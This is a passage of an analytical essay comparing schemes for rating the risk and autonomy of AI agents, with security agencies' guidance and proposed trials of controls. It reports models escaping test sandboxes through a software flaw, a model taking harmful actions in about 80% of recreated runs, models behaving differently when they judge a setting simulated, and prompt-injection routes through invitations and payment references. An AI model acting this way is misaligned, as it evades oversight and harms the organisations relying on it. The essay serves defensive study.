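The police tip is the case closest to mislabeling. The list of forbidden actions didn't include submitting forms, so nothing was misconfigured and the model didn't have to bypass anything. Classifying that agent as a reader of web pages would have been wrong from the start. A list of permitted actions is safer than a list of forbidden ones because any action its author forgets stays blocked.

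OpenAI's July incident is the clearest example of a workaround, because its models used a previously unknown software flaw to get out of a sealed environment. In the UK government test, the organisers had deliberately given the model internet access, so there was no escape, and checking the configuration would have found nothing wrong.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside testers to verify isolation before every evaluation and to have the model probe the environment for weaknesses. It also asks them to confirm that each exercise has a solution, because an agent given an impossible task is more likely to look for a solution outside the exercise.

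Prompts should now state that the model "should not access the internet", rather than that it has no access. When the old statement was false, it did harm by giving the model a reason to treat real systems as simulated. The new wording is correct whatever the configuration, but it is only an instruction, and a model may not follow it.

### The six agencies' answer

The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partners published their guidance in May 2026, before these disclosures. They advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to use them only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. Much of their detailed advice, however, is about keeping a more capable agent at its assigned level.

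They recommend limits that an agent cannot override, enforced outside the model. In the four hacking exercises, a block on outgoing connections would have worked regardless of what the models concluded about their surroundings. But enforcement cannot correct a wrong label, and it can have flaws, as OpenAI discovered.

The agencies also want a central service to check permissions at every request. They describe a customer-support agent that receives broad access at start-up and includes a scheduling component from another company. An attacker takes over that component. The agent keeps relying on its saved permissions, so the attacker can reach account-management functions and then the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. If the system checked permissions at each request, the company could withdraw the agent's access as soon as it noticed the problem. Such checks would still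 miss a harmful combination of individually permitted requests.

The guidance also recommends dividing the work among agents with separate roles, which it calls "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator". In the calendar example, a reader could open a stranger's invitation but could not act on instructions hidden in it, because it would have no booking tool. An actuator could make bookings but would never see the invitation.

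A false description could still lead to a bad booking, as it could with the two-model design for information-flow control. The agencies suggest requiring several agents to agree on actions with moderate stakes, and adding a human when the stakes are high. Agreement between agents is a much weaker check if they all run on the same model and have read the same text.

Finally, the agencies recommend widening an agent's access and independence in stages, and reversing the process after failures. AWS recommends a similar progression. Agents must not be able to change their own privileges.

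The weakness of this approach is that good behaviour at one stage may not predict behaviour at the next. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misbehaviour as severe as that in the hacking exercises. A model's record may also not apply to its successor. When Anthropic recreated one of the exercises, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two later models did so about 30% of the time. Behaviour improved in this case, but another update could make it worse, so an organisation should not give a new model the same freedom because of its predecessor's record.

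### What evidence would show that these measures work

The guidance contains no measurements of how well its recommendations work. The agencies also admit that current methods for evaluating agents vary with the scenario and capture real conditions only partly. Direct trials could fill some of the gap:

| Measure | Trial | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval | Plant fake dangerous requests in employees' normal work, with some people reviewing every action and others only serious ones | People who see only serious requests still approve most of the dangerous ones |
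| Enforcement outside the model | Attempt each forbidden action before a run | An attempt succeeds |
| A check at every request | Withdraw a permission while the agent is working | The next request still succeeds |
| Separate roles | Plant hostile instructions where only the reader will find them | The actuator carries them out |
| Autonomy in stages | Compare the rate of unwanted actions before and after each stage | The rate rises and nobody restores the old limits |

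A limit such as a network block is easier to test than a model's restraint, because the block gives the same result whether or not the model treats the situation as a test. In Anthropic's recreated exercise, the two later models took harmful actions only after generating text that correctly described their surroundings as simulated. The results therefore don't show what those models would do on the real internet.

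Small trials can also make a control look more reliable than it is. If a control stops all 100 independent attempts in a trial, its true failure rate could still be about 3%, since a control that fails 3% of the time has a 5% chance of passing such a trial (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Ruling out a failure rate above 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure. Even then, the result applies only to the kinds of attempt tested, and a real attacker would look for others.

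Organisations could also measure drift by counting how many of their agents have more access than their assigned level allows, and how long each discrepancy lasted before someone noticed. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies publish figures on how well they oversee their agents' actions, and Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators verify its own figures. Anthropic has also given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, access to staff and transcripts for an investigation of the four hacking incidents. Outside checks matter because nearly all the evidence about approval and drift comes from Anthropic, which makes the models, sells the automatic checker and chose what to disclose.

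## One level or several scores?

An agent's assigned level can leave out something important even when the agent stays at that level. AWS defines agency and autonomy separately, but its matrix gives both the same rating in every scope. Two scales with four ratings each allow 16 combinations, and the matrix includes only the four in which the ratings match.

The other twelve include ordinary systems. Safin and Balta's Supertool, which alters official records and sends formal notices, but only when an official triggers each step, has high agency and low autonomy. Since a person authorises every change, AWS's May criterion puts it in Scope 2, where agency is supposed to be "limited". A calendar assistant that asks before booking a meeting belongs in the same scope. Both need a secure approval step, but the scope doesn't show that a wrongly approved notice could do far more damage than a wrongly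 approved meeting.

In its post on security principles, AWS describes the matrix as a way to match the strictness of controls to a system's "autonomy level", which suggests a single scale. The agency ratings would then describe what agents at each level of autonomy can typically do. That may hold for most of the agents companies build, but it doesn't help an assessor whose agent is an exception.

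### Huang's nine combinations

This pairing is the target of Huang's second objection. To separate agents that write with approval from agents that read unsupervised, Huang proposes a grid with two scales. The rows show what the agent can do with data, and the columns, which Huang labels "agency level", show its autonomy. An agent's score is its row number multiplied by its column number:

| Data operations | Low autonomy (1): people approve most or all decisions | Medium autonomy (2): people approve high-risk operations | High autonomy (3): people review afterwards |
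|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only (1) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Write-only (2) | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Read and write (3) | 3 | 6 | 9 |

An agent that scores 1 or 2 is acceptable for most uses with standard controls. Agents that score 3 or 4 need enhanced monitoring, those that score 6 need approval from the organisation's leadership, and those that score 9 need a comprehensive security programme in which another AI system helps to oversee the agent.

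With separate scales for agency and autonomy, an organisation can raise one while lowering the other. Huang's suggested timetable keeps an agent read-only for the first year while its autonomy rises from low to high. The agent then gains write access, and its autonomy drops to medium. This is a sensible precaution, but AWS's scopes can't describe it because agency and autonomy always rise together in them.

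The rows are harder to tell apart than they look. One of Huang's examples is an agent that manages the configuration of a company's computers, changing test systems by itself and asking before it changes live ones. Huang classes it as write-only because it doesn't need to read sensitive application data. But it reads performance figures and configuration files, and it checks for settings that have drifted from their intended values. Huang's read-and-write row is for agents that discover information and act on it, which fits this agent well. Moving it to that row would raise its score from 2 × 2 = 4 to 3 × 2 = 6, so the leadership would have to approve it.

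### What multiplying ranks assumes

Huang's fraud-detection agent can only read but has high autonomy, so it scores 1 × 3 = 3. An agent that can write but needs approval for every change scores 2 × 1 = 2. By these scores, the fraud-detection agent is riskier and needs enhanced monitoring, while the writing agent needs only standard controls. This contradicts Huang's text, which describes the fraud-detection agent as the lower risk because an attacker who compromised the writing agent might get a malicious change approved.

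The numbers 1, 2 and 3 are only ranks, so they show that high autonomy is above medium but not how far above. Multiplying them treats them as amounts, as if high autonomy were three times as dangerous as low autonomy, and writing twice as dangerous as reading. Suppose another team agrees with Huang about the order of the rows but numbers them 1, 4 and 5 because it considers writing much more dangerous than reading. The monitor still scores 1 × 3 = 3, but the writer's score rises from 2 × 1 = 2 to 4 × 1 = 4, which reverses their ranking.

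If one agent ranks higher than another on one scale and at least as high on the other, its product is larger for any positive numbers that rise with the ranks. The nine cells form 36 pairs, and this holds for 27 of them. In the other nine pairs, each agent ranks higher on one scale and lower on the other, so the result depends on which numbers the team picks. The monitor and the approved writer are one of those nine pairs. To rank them, a team would need facts that the grid leaves out, such as how sensitive the payment data is and whether anyone could undo the writer's changes.

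### Multiplying and adding more factors

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025) multiplies four ratings:

system risk = criticality × autonomy × permission × impact

Criticality is how much the organisation depends on the system. Permission covers what the system can read, write, run or delegate, and impact is the most harm that one failure could plausibly cause. CBRA gives read-only access the lowest permission rating only if the data isn't sensitive. Reading sensitive data gets the middle rating, the same as making targeted changes.

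Its examples are less careful. The Alliance describes an agent that sorts an inbox and drafts replies as potentially low-risk if tightly sandboxed, because the user would probably notice a serious mistake. A user may well notice a bad draft, but not data leaking through an image URL. The low rating is justified only if the sandbox also blocks outbound channels.

CBRA's numbers are also inconsistent. The Alliance describes a five-point scale but gives only three values, low = 1, medium = 2 and high = 3. It rates an agent that can change access policies in a live system at 3, 2, 3 and 3. The product is 54, but the Alliance prints 48, which no four ratings from 1 to 3 can produce when multiplied. The Cloud Security Alliance's preview of CBRA, *Calibrating AI Controls to Real Risk* (2025), also gives 48.

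The figure may come from another version of the scale. The Delegation Risk Framework's *Attack Surface and Capability Metrics* describes CBRA ratings from 1 to 4, with totals of up to 256 and high risk starting at 25. Four such ratings can produce 48, for example as 4 × 3 × 2 × 2. Both 48 and 54 are above the high-risk threshold, so the slip wouldn't change the agent's tier. But companies that use different scales can't compare totals, because 54 is two thirds of the maximum on a three-point scale and about a fifth of it on a four-point scale.

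Multiplication also gives controls an arbitrary amount of credit. If the agent changed access policies without approval, its autonomy rating would be 3 and its total 81. An approval step that lowers the rating to 2 cuts the total by a third, to 54. The Alliance gives no measurement to support a cut of that size. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, human reviewers caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands.

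The Alliance advises assessors to keep the four ratings as well as the combined score, because equal scores can hide different risks. For example, an assistant that searches the whole company's email only when asked might get 1 for criticality, 1 for autonomy, 3 for permission and 3 for impact. An autonomous monitor that the company depends on, but that sees only harmless data, might get 3, 3, 1 and 1. Multiplying the ratings gives 9 for both. The assistant needs narrower access to data, but the same change would do little to reduce the monitor's risk.

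OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), a project that Huang chairs, adds its ratings together. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced the current draft on 19 March. AIVSS scores a particular vulnerability in an agent, not the agent as a whole. It starts from the vulnerability's severity on the ordinary CVSS scale, which runs to 10, and fills part of the remaining gap according to how agentic the system is:

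uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of ten factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

An assessor rates each of ten factors as 0, 0.5 or 1: autonomy, tools, reliance on natural language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, memory, changes of identity, work with other agents, and self-modification. The threat multiplier is 0.5 if nobody has shown how to exploit the vulnerability, 0.97 if someone has, and 1 if attackers are already exploiting it. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

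In one of OWASP's examples, an employee plants false material in the database that a public-relations agent consults, and the agent leaks internal information. The vulnerability has a CVSS score of 5.8, and the factors add up to 7.5. The uplift is 4.2 × 0.75 × 0.97 ≈ 3.06, so the score without mitigation is 8.9 (high). Strong safeguards would reduce it to 5.9 (medium).

OWASP tells users not to average AIVSS scores and to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equally urgent, because the scores rank risks without measuring the gaps between them. That is good advice, but it also applies to the inputs. The formula adds ten three-point ratings with equal weight, which assumes that long-term memory makes an agent more dangerous by the same amount as the ability to rewrite its own tools.

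The mitigation factor also has a large effect. Strong safeguards multiply a vulnerability's score by 0.67, and no score can exceed 10 before mitigation, so a vulnerability with strong safeguards scores at most 6.7, which is medium. OWASP chose 0.67 by consensus and calls it provisional until organisations report how well safeguards work in real deployments.

An agent with only read-only tools scores 0 on the tools factor, the same as one with no outside access. AIVSS can still count a loss of private data through its CVSS score, but the tools rating does not distinguish an assistant that can read everyone's email from one that can read nothing. Correcting this would hardly change the total, because half a point on one factor adds only about 0.2 in the public-relations example.

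### Letting the highest rating decide

A sum or an average can hide one serious danger among many low ratings. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, published in July 2026, avoids this by using the highest rating to set the tier. Assessors rate an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions. These include autonomy, reversibility and authority to act, as well as risks that a list of write permissions omits, such as the sensitivity of the data, harm from combining facts, and the ways data can leave. A 3 on any dimension puts the agent in the high-risk tier, as does the top level of autonomy on Feng and colleagues' scale.

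This rule works well for read-only systems. ARC's sample decision-support system only advises people and averages 1.42 across the dimensions, but it still falls in the high-risk tier because systems of this type may handle regulated medical or financial data.

However, the tiers separate few systems. An agent is low-risk only if it gets 1 on every dimension, and a single 2 makes it medium. ARC also compares the average rating with a threshold of 1.5, supposedly to separate low from medium, but this never changes the result because an average above 1 requires at least one rating of 2 or 3, which already rules out the low tier.

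Twelve dimensions with three ratings each allow 3¹² = 531,441 combinations. Only one is low-risk and 4,095 are medium, so more than 99% are high-risk even before accounting for the autonomy level. Real agents don't spread evenly over the combinations, but four of ARC's seven sample agents are high-risk, three are medium and none is low. A security team trying to identify its most dangerous agents might find most of its agents rated high-risk.

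A single disputed rating can also change the tier. ARC's sample agent for purchases and payments scores 1 for authority to act, although the scoring guide assigns 3 to full authority to execute transactions. A score of 3 would move the agent from medium to high risk.

OWASP's public-relations example contains a similar mistake. It gives the agent the full point for self-modification because the agent retrieves poisoned text, but the scoring guide requires that an agent be able to alter tools or control flow, or to generate or run code. Changing that rating from 1 to 0 lowers the score only from 8.9 to 8.4, which is still high. Summing many ratings makes a scheme less sensitive to an assessor's mistake, but also to a real danger that appears in only one rating.

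### Keeping the ratings apart

Some schemes keep their ratings separate. *Separating Capability from Permission*, from the oil company ExxonMobil, first rates what a system could do, from C1 for a simple pattern-recognition model to C5 for a system that could run a whole operation. This rating sets a ceiling on the system's permitted autonomy, which runs from A1 to A5. Reviewers then ask whether the risk is acceptable at the ceiling and, if not, move down a level and ask again. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the developers have to redesign the system.

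ExxonMobil has applied this to two systems in use. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It is capable of C4, but the company limits it to human supervision (A3) because an uncontrolled repair could corrupt other data that depends on the same source. The other helps engineers interpret about 20,000 field reports a year. It is capable of C3 but may only give advice (A2), partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down the well.

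The method avoids the problem with Huang's scores because nobody multiplies C4 by A3. Deciding how much risk is acceptable is still hard, and ExxonMobil uses its existing risk questionnaire to do it. An organisation without a good questionnaire would gain little from the levels alone. The method requires reviewers to rate the whole system, which matters in the drilling example because each component agent is only C3 but together they reach C4.

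The result is still one permitted level for everything a system does. Reavis asks whether a system might deserve Level 3 autonomy for some actions and Level 1 for others, and how a framework could allow for this without becoming unwieldy. Some security practitioners keep a table with a row for each workflow, and set separate levels for reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting. For example, the calendar assistant might be allowed to search calendars unattended and book internal meetings within limits, but have to ask before inviting an outsider and never be allowed to delete anything. Its row would also list the person responsible for the agent and the date its authority expires.

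Such a table separates sending from writing, while Meta's Rule of Two combines them in property C. It also describes the permissions an engineer has to configure. But it takes more work to maintain, and an accurate row is of little use if the calendar software can only grant or refuse all changes together.

### Three systems under five schemes

The schemes disagree even about simple systems. Consider these three:

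- An email summariser collects the day's messages when the user asks. One model call shortens each message and another combines the results, always in that order. The mail program displays the summary and loads any images from the web.
- A fraud monitor reads a bank's payments continuously, plans its own investigations and alerts the bank's staff. It cannot block a payment.
- A configuration agent examines a company's own settings, decides what to fix and asks a person to approve each change.

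| System | AWS | Huang's score | NVIDIA (0–3) | Reavis (0–5) | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email summariser | Scope 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | A, B and C: needs supervision |
| Fraud monitor | Unclear | 3 | 3 | 0 | A and B |
| Configuration agent | Scope 2 | 2 or 3 | 3 | 1 | B and C |

The email summariser is at or near the bottom of every scale except the Rule of Two, under which it is the only system that needs supervision. AWS, Huang and Reavis place it low because it cannot write and the user starts it, and NVIDIA places it low because its path is fixed. None of those four ratings would change if the mail program stopped loading remote images, so a reader can't tell from them whether private text can still leak through an image address.

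The fraud monitor is at the top of NVIDIA's scale because a model plans its steps in an open loop, and at the bottom of Reavis's because it takes no action. Huang's score falls between them because it multiplies the lowest rating for data operations by the highest for autonomy. AWS has no clear scope for an agent that directs itself but only reads. Under the Rule of Two, the monitor may run unsupervised because its alerts stay inside the bank, even though it reads private data and text from outsiders (anyone can write a payment reference). A fraudster could still mislead the monitor by writing in a payment reference that the bank has already checked the payment, though the rule limits what such a trick can do.

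The approval step explains most of the disagreement about the configuration agent. It keeps the agent low on AWS's and Reavis's scales, but NVIDIA's levels depend only on how the model chooses its steps, not on approval. Huang's score is 2 if the agent counts as write-only and 3 if examining the settings counts as reading. The Rule of Two does not require supervision as long as the agent reads only trusted settings. If the agent also read error logs containing text typed by visitors to the company's website, it would have all three properties, and the approval step would become its main protection.

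The three schemes disagree about which of these last two systems is riskier. Reavis's levels put the configuration agent higher, Huang's scores put the monitor equal or higher, and NVIDIA's levels rank the two equally. They disagree because each scheme measures something different, so if a company calls an agent "low" without naming the scheme, readers can't tell what it measured.

### What one level does well

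A single level is easy to remember. An employee can follow a rule such as "Scope 3 agents need a security review" without knowing anything about memory or data paths. *Separating Capability from Permission* also argues for simplicity, because the legal, risk and technical staff who take part in reviews may apply a complicated framework inconsistently or ignore it.

A single level is also easier to audit. To apply AWS's boundary between Scopes 2 and 3, an auditor checks whether the agent can change anything without specific approval. Classifying 200 agents this way takes 200 decisions, while rating each on ARC's twelve dimensions takes 2,400. Reavis estimates, from surveys and conversations with practitioners, that most organisations using agents have no formal classification of autonomy. A rough level would be more useful to them than a detailed assessment they might never finish.

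Deployment software can also enforce rules based on a single level, for example by preventing the launch of a Scope 3 agent that has no recorded approval. But the software can't determine from "Scope 3" alone which mailbox to close or which web addresses to block, so an engineer still needs the details behind the level.

Separate ratings supply some of those details, provided each one corresponds to a control. A high rating for data sensitivity means the agent needs narrower access, and a high rating for outgoing paths means it needs network limits. ARC's separate ratings would point an engineer to the summariser's image leak, which "Scope 1" would not. Separate ratings also show what has changed. If an agent gains a web-search tool but loses permission to edit records, its overall level might stay the same even though it needs quite different controls.

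It helps to record separate ratings even where managers see only a single label, because an organisation can always work out the label from the ratings but cannot recover the ratings from the label. There is still reason to limit the number of dimensions, since each one takes time to assess and is another point on which assessors may disagree.

### Whether assessors agree and ratings predict harm

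None of the documents describing these schemes reports testing whether independent assessors give the same agent the same rating, or whether higher-rated agents later cause more harm. ARC acknowledges that different interpretations can produce different results, and presents its sample scores as illustrations. ExxonMobil leaves for future work the question of how its level assignments vary. Reavis asks what an audit of an autonomy level would look like.

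Agreement between assessors would be easy to test. A company could give ten assessors the same 30 system descriptions and compare their ratings, but it would have to correct for agreement by chance. If two assessors each put 80% of agents in the high tier and 20% in the medium tier at random, they would agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, so actual agreement of 75% would be only slightly better than guessing. ARC's tiers would especially need this correction because so many agents could end up in the high tier.

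Assessors are less likely to agree fully when a scheme has many dimensions. If two assessors agree on each of twelve ratings 90% of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they produce identical sets of ratings only 0.9¹² ≈ 28% of the time. However, they can see which dimension they disagree about and improve its definition. With a single level, they might choose the same number for incompatible reasons without realizing it.

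Testing whether ratings predict incidents would be much harder. Serious incidents are probably rare, so a study would need many agents. If 1% of low-rated agents and 2% of high-rated agents had an incident each year, a one-year study would need about 2,300 agents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The ratings also change the outcome they are supposed to predict. High-rated agents receive stricter controls, so they might have no more incidents than low-rated ones even if the ratings were accurate. Researchers could avoid this problem by attacking test copies that lack the extra controls. They would have to count leaks and misleading answers as harms, because counting only unauthorised changes would favour any scheme that rates read-only agents as safe.
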